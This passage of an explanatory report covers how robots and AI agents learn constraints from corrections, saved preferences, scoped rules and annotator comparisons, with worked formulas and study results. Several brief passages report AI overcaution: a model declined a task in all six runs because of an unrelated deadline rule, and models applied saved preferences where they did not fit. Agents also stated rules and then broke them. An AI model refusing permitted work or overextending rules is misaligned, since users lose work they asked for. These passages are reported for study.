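β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

As in the noisy-choice formula, β measures how reliably the person seems to pursue the robot's estimate of what they want. k counts the independent ways in which the person can push the arm, and λ is again the penalty on effort. For example, suppose k/2λ is 1 and a push of strength 2 would have been enough. A push of strength 2.1 then gives a β of about 2.4, while a push of strength 6 gives about 0.03, which is good reason to doubt the robot's interpretation.

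The robot turns β into a probability, w, that the correction concerns a feature it knows, and scales the update accordingly. Bobu and colleagues write their equations in terms of costs, which reverses the signs. In terms of rewards, the rule becomes:

θ_new = θ_old + α w [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

This is the plain update when w is 1, and the robot learns nothing from the push when w is 0. To relate values of β to probabilities, the researchers told 12 people which feature to correct, recorded their pushes, and calculated β with that feature either included in the robot's list or left out.

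In a further study, 12 people corrected the height or the tilt of a cup. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating confidence brought its behaviour significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the plain update did. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants noticed less false learning, but they did not feel that the robot understood them or completed the task any better, as one would expect, since a robot that ignores a correction about tilt still tilts the cup.

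The estimate can also be too high or too low. The same researchers asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their body. Some of the paths also avoided a laptop, and because the robot had a feature for laptops but none for people, it confidently inferred that the laptop was the reason. In the opposite case, a clumsy push meant to correct a familiar feature can look like a push about an unknown one, so the robot ignores a valid correction. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence in every interpretation could stop and ask the person what they meant.

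### Corrections in words

Words can supply the missing feature directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX that uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features. A user might tell a robot carrying coffee, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX then makes up to three kinds of edit:

- It adds a feature if nothing on the list covers the complaint. In this case the language model writes code to measure the distance to the laptop.
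- It generalizes a feature if the reason for the complaint seems broader than the words. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic devices.
- It masks, or removes, features that don't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

Demonstrations still set the weights. This split suits both channels because people can identify a laptop more easily with a sentence than with a push, and a recorded path shows how far away to stay.

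The researchers first tested whether the robot needed all three edits, using simple tasks on a grid. They scored behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX averaged at least 0.91 in all seven kinds of scenario. A system that could only add features scored 1.00 when adding was enough, but 0.59 when the robot needed to generalize. In separate tests of each edit, with 105 trials per edit, the error rates were 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalizing and 3.8% for masking. These rates are low for a single edit, but some mistakes are likely over a long series of corrections.

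In the user study, 12 people, five of them new to robots, typed corrections to a simulated arm as the objects on the table changed. Each person gave five corrections to FLEX, five to the add-only system, and five to a system that started with a long list of features and removed some. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding their intent. FLEX also beat the add-only system on task performance and on avoiding unintended consequences, but the differences in ease of use were not significant. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, without anyone correcting the arm while it moved, and FLEX had learned the intended preferences by the end of the sequence.

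The researchers chose only broad preferences in advance, such as avoiding all electronics, so the study did not test whether FLEX would overgeneralize a complaint about just one laptop. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which works less well for unusual personal preferences. And it uses words only to decide which features matter. If the user says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores "even further", which is the point of the correction.

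### What silence means

If people correct mistakes, a learner can treat the absence of a correction as weak approval. This gives it far more data, because people leave most of what a system does uncorrected. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), methods such as *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake.

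The value of silence depends on how many mistakes people miss. Let p be the probability that an action breaks a constraint, m the probability that the person lets a breach pass, and u the probability that they correct something acceptable. Then:

P(breach, given silence) = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − u)]

Suppose one in five of a coding agent's edits breaks a constraint, and the developer never objects to an acceptable edit. If the developer catches 90% of the breaches, an edit they don't object to has a 2.4% chance of being a breach. If they review only half of the edits, they catch 45% of the breaches, and the chance rises to 12.1%. If they review none, it stays at the original 20%. The agent can't know which of these figures applies unless it can tell whether the developer is reviewing its edits.

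Even an attentive person takes time to react to an error. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons had eight people watch a robot arm insert pegs, pour foam balls from a cup, and draw on a whiteboard. The researchers programmed errors into the movements, and participants could push the arm or press an emergency stop. Participants responded a significant time after an error began, so the path just before a correction often contained behaviour they already disliked.

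Pang and colleagues therefore count the corrected path as a good example and the path it replaced as an example of what to avoid. This performed significantly better than adding only the corrected path. But the learner still has to estimate where the mistake began. If it places the start too early, it will also learn to avoid the acceptable movements before the mistake.

### What changes the corrections people give

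A robot's behaviour affects when people correct it. Wang and colleagues had 60 people supervise an arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes, 64 times per person. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and 25% for the others. The arm took direct paths for some participants, legible paths for others (exaggerated so that an observer could guess the target early), and paths that hid the target for the rest.

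People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, thinking people would trust the competent robot and wait longer before stepping in. With legible paths, people made corrections when an average of 16.1% of the competent robot's path remained, compared with 4.4% for the incompetent one. For direct paths, the figures were 14.2% and 4.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more from a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. They found no evidence that legible movement by itself led to earlier or more accurate corrections.

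These results are a problem for a learner that assumes everyone has a fixed tolerance for error. A late correction could mean either that the person found the earlier movement acceptable or that they had low expectations and waited to see what would happen. The statistics treat each correction as independent, although many came from the same people, so the differences may be less certain than they look.

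People also corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's movements that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent one, so a correction is not always evidence of a mistake.

The findings on missed mistakes are less reliable. Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. But the incompetent robot was due to fail 48 times per person, so 11.3% would mean about five missed failures. That would be 26% of the roughly 21 trials people left uncorrected, but the paper gives 4.1%. The numbers fit closely if the labels on the two measures were swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, which would reverse the conclusion and fit the common concern that people pay less attention to a reliable machine. A lack of correction would still be stronger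 evidence of success with the competent robot, because it makes fewer mistakes to miss.

The study also gives a small reason for caution about judging corrections by their efficiency. People who used more force tended to place the shape slightly more precisely, so extra effort can be a sign of care. The method of Bobu and colleagues instead treats it as a sign that the person wanted something else.

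### Constraints that nobody sees broken

Corrections can draw out tacit constraints, but only if the system breaks one and someone notices. A robot that has never carried coffee near a laptop gets no correction about laptops. A developer who reads only the changes to the discount code will not object to the edited migration file, and a forbidden command may leave no trace in the files. People are therefore most likely to correct obvious and frequent breaches, while a rare and serious one may go uncorrected until it does real damage.

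A correction also arrives after the behaviour has started. In Wang and colleagues' study, people often stepped in near the end of the movement, which was early enough to put a shape in the right hole. Stepping in that late would not prevent spilled coffee or a deleted database. Systems can reduce this problem by showing their plans before they act. Participants in the FLEX study objected to a simulated path before any real arm moved, and a coding agent can list the files it plans to change. This works only for constraints whose violation is visible in the plan. A list of files would show the migration edit but not the size of the rewrite.

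Watching the system is usually the most demanding part of correcting it. Learning from pushes reduced the force and time that people spent on corrections, but they still had to stand beside the robot arm and watch it work. A developer can't do that for an agent that works through the night. They can review its work in the morning, when one objection may apply to dozens of edits, or ask the agent to pause before certain actions. Either way, they save little effort if the agent doesn't retain the correction and they have to watch for the same mistake in the next task.

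## Setting how far a rule or correction applies

An agent that retains a correction has to decide where else it applies. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who doesn't want emojis in emails to their boss. This correction states its scope more clearly than most, but it doesn't settle whether the user also wants to avoid emojis in a chat message to the boss or an email to the boss's manager.

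A tester can find out how an agent has understood the remark by sorting test cases into three groups:

- **In scope:** an email asking the boss for a day off, or a reply to Maria, whom the user's contacts list as their manager.
- **Similar but out of scope:** an email to a friend, or a birthday card for a colleague.
- **Unrelated:** a recipe or a packing list.

The user has to decide the doubtful cases, such as the chat message, before anyone can score them.

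The compliance rate is the share of in-scope cases in which the agent follows the constraint, and the spillover rate is the share of out-of-scope cases in which the constraint changes what the agent does. Measuring spillover requires comparing the agent's behaviour before and after the correction, because an agent that never put emojis in recipes hasn't overgeneralized by leaving them out.

Suppose there are ten cases of each kind, eight of the ten similar cases are emails, and the agent used emojis in all 30 cases before the correction:

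| What the agent does afterwards | Compliance | Spillover, similar cases | Spillover, unrelated cases | Spillover, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the correction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drops emojis everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drops emojis from every email | 100% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Drops emojis if the request contains the word "boss" | 40% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Drops emojis from emails to the boss | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

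Compliance alone can't distinguish the agent that understood the remark from the one that stopped using emojis altogether, and the agent that ignored the user gets a perfect score on spillover. The combined spillover rate can also mislead because it depends on the mix of cases. Adding 80 more unrelated cases would lower the rate from 40% to 8% for the agent that drops emojis from every email, so it is better to report the similar cases separately.

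### Early evidence that feedback spreads

Stephan and colleagues measured both kinds of error with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts. They wrote half of the feedback themselves and generated the rest with GPT-4. They then compared several ways of teaching it to Mistral-7B, a small language model. With the existing methods, the better the model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed in other contexts.

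Their own method, C3PO, retrains the model on three datasets. For the in-scope set, GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies, and the model answers each one, then revises its answer to follow the feedback. For the near-scope set, GPT-4 writes similar requests to which the feedback doesn't apply. For the out-of-scope set, the researchers take unrelated requests from an existing collection. In both the near-scope and out-of-scope sets, the model's original answers are examples of what should stay the same.

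Training minimizes a combined loss, a number that is lower when the model behaves as intended:

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(similar)

The first term teaches the new behaviour through direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers:

L_DPO = −E[ ln σ( ln[π_θ(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − ln[π_θ(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ) ]

Here x is the request, y⁺ is the revised answer and y⁻ is the original answer. π₀ is an answer's probability under the model before training, and π_θ is its probability under the model being trained. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two models are identical when training starts, so the loss for each pair is then −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the loss falls to −ln 0.8, about 0.22.

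The other two terms protect existing behaviour:

L_SFT = −E[ ln π_θ(y|x) ]

In these terms, y is the model's original answer to an unrelated or similar request. The loss rises if training makes that answer less likely. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much this protection matters compared with learning the feedback.

The researchers scored how much better the adapted model followed the feedback than the original did on in-scope requests, where 1 is the best possible score. For the other requests, they scored how much the model's behaviour changed in either direction, where 0 means no change:

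| Method | Improvement in scope | Change out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Preference training without the protective terms | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Stephan and colleagues summarize the result as a 30% reduction in overgeneralization. Their averages suggest an even larger reduction compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, from 0.503 to 0.150, but compliance also fell somewhat. Asking the model to reason about whether the feedback applied mostly made it follow the feedback less often, whether or not it applied.

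These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Mistral-7B is far weaker than current models, and agents today usually save a correction as text instead of retraining on it.

### How newer models apply saved preferences

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models that had a user's preferences in memory. The models wrote formal messages, such as a loan application or a letter to a tax agent. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. Bold formatting might suit the tax letter, for example, but jokes would not.

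The four largest models applied suitable preferences at almost the same rate but differed greatly in how often they applied unsuitable ones. The researchers then added an instruction to use only the preferences that suited the task:

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable, with instruction | Unsuitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
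| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models adjust how strongly they apply preferences in general instead of choosing which ones to apply. This fits the results without an added instruction better than the results with one. Adding one instruction removed most of Gemini's misuse while lowering compliance by less than four percentage points, a much better tradeoff than Mistral-7B showed in 2024.

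Most of the saved preferences had no stated scope, so the models had to infer it from social norms. The emoji remark gives models more information about where it applies. But the researchers removed every case on which their three annotators disagreed, so the remaining cases were fairly easy. Preferences for emojis and nicknames were among the hardest for the models to suppress. The models could list every saved preference when asked, so forgetting did not cause this difficulty.

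Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, compared how often people and models recognize that a saved preference is irrelevant to a request, such as a liking for music with a strong rhythm when the user asks for audio to help them sleep. People recognized this 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1 and 12% for GPT-5, even though the prompt told the models to judge whether the preference applied. Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst, at 6%.

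Their remedy takes account of how the user phrased the request:

P(intent | memory, request) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose that, based on the saved preference, there is an 80% chance that the user wants rhythmic music and a 20% chance that they want something calm. Someone who wanted rhythmic music would ask for "sleep audio" perhaps 5% of the time, and someone who wanted calm music 60% of the time. Multiplying each chance by the matching rate gives 0.04 and 0.12, so after a request for "sleep audio", the chance that the user wants rhythmic music falls to 25%. Feng and colleagues report that this approach fixed about 80% of the bad responses they had collected from a commercial assistant.

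### Where the scope gets lost

An agent can lose a correction's scope when it writes a note or when it later uses the note. *The Memory Trap* (2026) separates these two errors by comparing the situations in which the original exchange justifies the behaviour, those that the saved note covers, and those in which the agent acts on the note. If the agent saves the emoji remark as "user dislikes emojis", the note is already too broad. If it saves the full remark but still removes emojis from a message to a friend, the error occurs when it uses the note.

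An agent that follows a note exactly will still make mistakes if the note is too broad. Suppose a user dislikes emojis only in emails to their boss, which make up 5% of their messages. An agent that follows the note "user dislikes emojis" will wrongly apply it to the other 95%. The user can catch this error by reading the note, but only a test of the agent's behaviour will reveal whether it fails to follow an accurate note.

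Sometimes the original exchange doesn't settle how far a correction applies. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a household robot that can put a glass of water beside a laptop near the edge of a table or in a clear space in the middle. If the household objects to the first place without saying why, the robot can't tell whether to keep drinks away from laptops or from table edges. The household's reaction to a glass beside a laptop in the middle of the table would help show which. Until such a case comes up, a robot that extends the objection only to places that look similar may apply it too narrowly, while one that adopts a general rule may choose the wrong rule. Demonstrations can produce over-broad bans for much the same reason.

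### From remembering a correction to following it

Even a note with the right scope doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured the difference using 32 long records of one person's work with coding agents. They found 142 cases in which an agent had done something the user corrected, such as leaving debug files behind. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, and left the relevant preference out of each task's instructions. The researchers then gave six models the user's past preferences in different forms:

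| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it. Removing irrelevant rules didn't help. The best condition added both clearer scope and checks on the agent's work, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. One researcher labelled the checks and another reviewed them, and all the preferences came from one person, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) also found that models often fail to act on preferences they recall, most commonly because they misunderstand them.

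TellOnce itself turns corrections into rules without retraining the agent:

1. It reads the user's message and looks for a possible correction. In doubtful cases, it assumes there may be one.
2. It uses the recent conversation to work out what the user meant, and supports its interpretation with exact quotations from the user.
3. It decides whether the correction should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, it saves no rule.
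4. It records the required behaviour together with its scope, conditions and exceptions.
5. It compares the result with existing rules, then revises, replaces or adds to them. "Be detailed this time" leaves an older rule about short answers alone, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.
6. It tries to write a check. A language model generates examples in which the agent follows the rule, breaks it, or does something to which it doesn't apply. A separate call to the model labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce activates the check only if these labels and the check's own results all match the expected answers.
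7. In later tasks, it selects the rules that apply, shows them to the agent and runs the checks. A failed check can block an action or send the work back for revision.

For the emoji remark, the examples in step 6 might be a plain email to the boss, an email to the boss with a smiley, and a cheerful message to a friend. The message to the friend tests the rule's scope before the rule can interfere with real messages. If TellOnce can't produce a reliable check, it still shows the agent the rule as guidance.

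### Results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce with three simulated users, each with a hidden list of preferences. The agents received corrections during a set of learning tasks, then worked on new tasks without further feedback. On a benchmark called ClawArena, the share of test questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference was:

| Model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem, the best competing system | TellOnce's rules as plain text | Full TellOnce |
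|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |

For the two GPT models, about half of the improvement over PGMem came from the rules themselves. Most of the rest came from checking the work, since selecting relevant rules reduced violations by only a few points. On travel-planning tasks from another benchmark, violation rates were 12.6–14.5% for TellOnce and 15.6–36.5% for PGMem. Task completion scores changed little.

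The gains may well be smaller in ordinary use. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the violations, so the checks may have steered agents towards work that this model scores highly. The researchers also tested their simulation procedure against real corrections from five people. It was good at predicting when a person would object, but it identified the preference behind the objection only 66.8% of the time.

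The violation rate also covers only preferences that apply to the task at hand, so an agent that applied every rule everywhere could still score well. Smaller tests give a better idea of how well TellOnce handles scope. Given 192 instructions with known scope, it saved none of the 48 that applied only to the current task and none of the 24 with an unclear trigger. It saved 113 of the 120 that should have lasted, and captured the full meaning of 105.

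TellOnce selected rules less accurately as they accumulated. With 47 saved rules, 84.8% of those it selected for a task were relevant, and it found 93.3% of the relevant ones. With 497, these figures fell to 70.2% and 80.0%. So even if every rule has the right scope, a large collection makes a system more likely to apply irrelevant rules and miss relevant ones.

### Corrections that don't reach far enough

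Undergeneralization is easy to miss because the agent seems to have learned. For example, it leaves emojis out of the next email to "my boss" but puts them in a reply to Maria, who is the boss. The in-scope test cases therefore need to include some that look quite different from the original case.

How far an instruction reaches also depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model takes instructions literally and does not extend them from one item to another on its own. The guide recommends stating the scope, for example by telling the model to format every section a certain way, not just the first. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that forceful wording meant for less responsive models, such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use a tool too often. The same sentence can therefore be applied too narrowly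 or too broadly depending on the model, so it makes sense to repeat the scope tests after changing models.

A reason helps the agent judge the scope, as it does with written rules. Anthropic suggests explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud instead of just forbidding ellipses, so that the model can also avoid other symbols the engine can't pronounce. In the emoji example, if the user says "my boss finds them unprofessional," the agent should probably leave them out of chat messages to the boss too. If the reason is that her email program shows them as empty boxes, emojis are probably fine in chat, but the agent should probably keep other unusual symbols out of her emails.

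Automatic checks can also apply too narrowly or too broadly. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks of using AI agents to maintain a personal collection of documents and scripts. One check was meant to block a destructive command but missed it when extra options came before the key words. The same tool also blocked a harmless edit that merely quoted a forbidden command. Each check added for outdated documentation stopped a particular kind of error, but a different kind appeared within one to nine days.

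### Rules that outlive their reason

A rule can also lose its purpose over time. The boss may leave, or a newer model may stop making the mistake. Old rules usually stay in the rules file anyway. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project, the rules grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words in 41 days, even though one cleanup had removed about a third of the text.

To test whether old fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5, running each three times with the fix and three times without it. The model declined one of the tasks in all six runs because of an unrelated rule about approaching deadlines. In three of the other four tasks, the failure never occurred, even without the fix. In the remaining task, where the fix was an automatic check, the model left outdated counts in the documentation all three times without the check and corrected them in both of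 the runs it completed with the check.

This is weak evidence for deleting rules. Only one of the three tasks without failures both removed a written rule and put the agent in a situation where the rule mattered. Three runs are also very few, since an agent that fails 63% of the time would still get through three runs without a failure about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 runs without a failure. That would be affordable, because the 30 runs in the main experiment cost about $3.55 in total.

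*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old instructions told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. The new ones tell it to match the surrounding code, so the number of comments can vary by project.

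Coding evaluations can miss broken process constraints, so before retiring a rule, a team needs to check the behaviour it controls. If a single breach would be serious, the rule may be worth keeping even when the agent no longer seems to need it.

Repeated runs also can't show whether what the user wants has changed. If the new boss likes emojis, an agent that perfectly follows the old rule against them is still wrong, and only the user can point that out.

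### Setting the scope when making a correction

The best time to settle the scope is usually when the person makes the correction, because they still remember what bothered them. For a correction that may matter again, the person and the agent can go through these steps:

1. The person says how long the correction lasts and where it applies, such as "this time", "in this project" or "in every email to my boss". They add the reason if it isn't obvious.
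2. The agent repeats the rule in one sentence, including its scope and any exceptions, before saving it.
3. The agent asks about one or two doubtful cases, such as "Does this include chat messages to your boss?" It chooses cases in which a narrow and a broad reading would lead to different behaviour.
4. The agent saves the agreed rule with the person's original words, the reason, the date and the version of the model. The original words make it possible to correct a bad summary later.
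5. The agent or a separate checker tries the rule on a few in-scope, similar and unrelated cases, and compares the results with the agent's behaviour before the correction.
6. The person or team reviews the rule when the model changes, when the reason no longer holds, or when someone has to override it.

A temporary correction needs only the first step. If the person doesn't have time for questions, the agent can start with the narrowest reasonable scope and ask later, before it does anything hard to undo that the rule might cover.

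If the developer in the discount example types "leave the old migration files alone", the agent could reply, "I'll restore the file. In this project, I won't edit migration files that are already on the main branch, but I'll still add new ones. Does that include the reporting database?" The developer can answer in one word, and the agent won't have to guess whether the rule covers the next folder or forbids new migration files.

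## Conveying constraints through annotators when training language models

Training changes a model for everyone who uses it, whereas a correction saved by an agent changes how it works for one person or team. The company that sets the constraints usually passes them on through annotators, who are people or other models that write or judge example answers. A constraint can therefore get lost between the company and the annotator or between the annotator and the model.

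When instructions leave something out, annotators fall back on their own assumptions, and the model learns those too. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) gives an example from OpenAI, where some annotators ranking answers to messages about self-harm favoured those that included a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

All the channels appear in training:

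- **Demonstrations:** An annotator writes a good answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce it.
- **Comparisons:** An annotator picks the better of two answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning.
- **Corrections:** An annotator criticizes an answer, marks the errors in it or edits it.
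- **Stated rules:** The company writes a policy for whoever judges the answers. A rule given at run time, such as a line in a rules file, reaches the agent as words, but a rule in an annotator's instructions usually reaches the model only as scores.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, order training methods by how much of the original feedback they keep, from full written critiques down to a single number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, show that a single number can hide differences between critiques. An annotator might call one answer correct but redundant and another compact but full of typos, yet both might score 0.8. They instead train the model on each answer together with its critique, then ask it for an answer that would earn a good critique. In pilot experiments,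 this matched or beat methods that use scores.

### What a comparison leaves out

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the noisy-choice model of Jeon and colleagues with only two options:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

r is the reward model's score for an answer, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as before. Training lowers the loss −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

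If p is the probability that the annotator picks A, the choice carries this much information, in bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, when the annotator is equally likely to prefer either, and at most 0.29 bits when one answer has a 95% chance of being preferred. Suppose an answer broke one of 23 equally likely rules. Identifying the rule takes log₂ 23, or about 4.5 bits, so it would take at least five comparisons even if annotators made no mistakes and every pair were perfectly chosen, while an annotator who can name the rule needs to do so only once.

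The formula also doesn't show what decided the choice. Suppose an annotator compares two patches for the discount bug. Patch A passes all the tests but edits an old migration file. Patch B leaves the file alone but fails some tests. Apart from the file, A is worth 3 points more than B, and the annotator deducts w points for the edit:

| Annotator's view of the edit | What the annotator sees | Chance of choosing A |
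|---|---|---|
| No objection (w = 0) | The whole patch | 95% |
| Mild objection (w = 2) | The whole patch | 73% |
| Strong objection (w = 6) | The whole patch | 5% |
| Strong objection (w = 6) | Only the test results | 95% |

An annotator who objects to the forbidden method but sees only the test results chooses it as often as one who doesn't object. Even an annotator who sees the whole patch usually chooses the forbidden method if their objection is mild. A learner that assigned equal probability to "no objection" and "mild objection" would gain, on average, only about 0.07 bits of information from the choice about which is true.

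The training step can then teach the opposite of the constraint. Suppose the reward model gives a weight to each feature of a patch and adds them up. One step on the loss changes the weights by

θ_new = θ_old + α[1 − σ(r(A) − r(B))] × [φ(A) − φ(B)]

where φ lists a patch's features and α sets the size of the step. This is nearly the same rule that the robot of Losey and colleagues used to learn from a push, and it has the same weakness. With both weights starting at zero and α set to 1, choosing A over B has this effect:

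| | Weight on passing the tests | Weight on editing an old migration |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After A beats B | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| After C beats A | +0.5 | −0.12 |

The reward model gives the migration edit as much credit as passing the tests. Comparing patch A with patch C, which passes the tests without touching the migration file, corrects this. The two patches are identical except for the edit, so an annotator's choice between them depends only on the constraint. But someone has to suspect the constraint before preparing such a pair, and the same is true of demonstrations designed to test a constraint.

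### Asking about one rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave annotators explicit rules to help train Sparrow, a DeepMind system that answered questions with the help of web searches. The researchers wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In one task, annotators chose the best of several replies. In another, each annotator saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model to predict which replies people would prefer, and another to estimate the chance that a conversation broke a given rule.

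Training on preferences alone made people like the model's replies much more, but it also made the model break the rules more often. Many of the people who chose between replies had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke rules. When people tried to make the best version trained on both preferences and rule judgments break a rule, it did so in 8% of the conversations.

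Specific rules also made annotators more consistent. The researchers collected 1,078 conversations, half from people trying to break a specific rule and half from people trying to break one general rule against harmful statements. Two people rated each conversation against every rule. Their agreement on whether any specific rule had been broken was 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the general rule, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Specific rules also helped classifiers. One that took the rule as an input and trained on half of the training conversations ranked a violating conversation above a compliant one 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a general classifier trained on all of them.

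An agreement of 0.53 is still low. A list of rules also misses whatever its writers didn't think of, and at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule turned up harms that no specific rule covered. Keeping one broad question alongside the specific ones therefore helps find tacit constraints. Sparrow also did not improve on five rules, including those against medical advice and insults. The researchers had collected less data on these, partly to protect annotators from upsetting material.

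Explicit rules did not become hard limits either. When Sparrow chose among several candidate replies, it scored each one as

[exp(p) / (exp(p) + exp(p̄))] × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

where p is the reply's preference score, p̄ is the average preference score, and each f is the estimated chance that the reply follows one of the n rules. Suppose there are 23 rules, and a reply certainly follows 22 of them but has only a 10% chance of following the last. The rule part of the score is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90. If people like this reply one point more than average, it scores 0.66, while an average reply that follows every rule scores 0.5. Sparrow would choose the reply that almost certainly breaks a rule. Averaging over a longer list makes each breach cheaper, so a constraint that nobody may trade away needs a separate check.

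### Marking the error instead of ranking the answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark where and how a model's answers went wrong. The model answered questions using supplied passages. Annotators highlighted irrelevant or repetitive text and factual errors, noted missing information, and wrote a corrected version. They also compared answers in the usual way.

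Each task took about six minutes per question, while writing a full answer took about 15 minutes in an earlier project. Each comparison task covered four answers, or six pairs, so annotators handled quite different amounts of material in the same six minutes. Two annotators agreed on 83% of the short text segments they checked for irrelevance, 92% of the sentences they checked for factual errors, and 85% of the answers they judged for completeness. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. The percentages don't correct for chance agreement, so they are not comparable with Sparrow's.

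A reward model trained on overall preferences predicted annotators' choices 57.2% of the time, barely better than chance. One trained to judge completeness alone picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. In the final test, people preferred the model trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on comparisons in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. This advantage is small, but the errors show a clearer pattern: training on comparisons reduced factual mistakes but made irrelevant and repetitive text more common than before.

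Separate scores also showed the researchers that the requirements conflict. When they removed the score for relevance, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 words as the model copied text from the passages. When they removed the score for accuracy, the model gave short answers and made things up. Most of these requirements concern the outcome, but annotators could just as well use the method on a log of an agent's actions, marking the action that broke a rule.

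### Giving the policy to an AI judge

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgments of harmfulness with a list of 16 written principles and a model that applied them. Training had two stages:

1. The model answered a provocative request, criticized its own answer in the light of a principle chosen at random, and rewrote it. After several rounds of this, the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers.
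2. A model compared pairs of answers using a principle from the list. The researchers combined these comparisons with human judgments of helpfulness to train a reward model, and used it for reinforcement learning.

The stages turn stated rules first into corrections and then into comparisons. Testers rated the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it explained its objections instead of giving evasive answers. With too much training, however, it became preachy and added stock reassurances to many replies.

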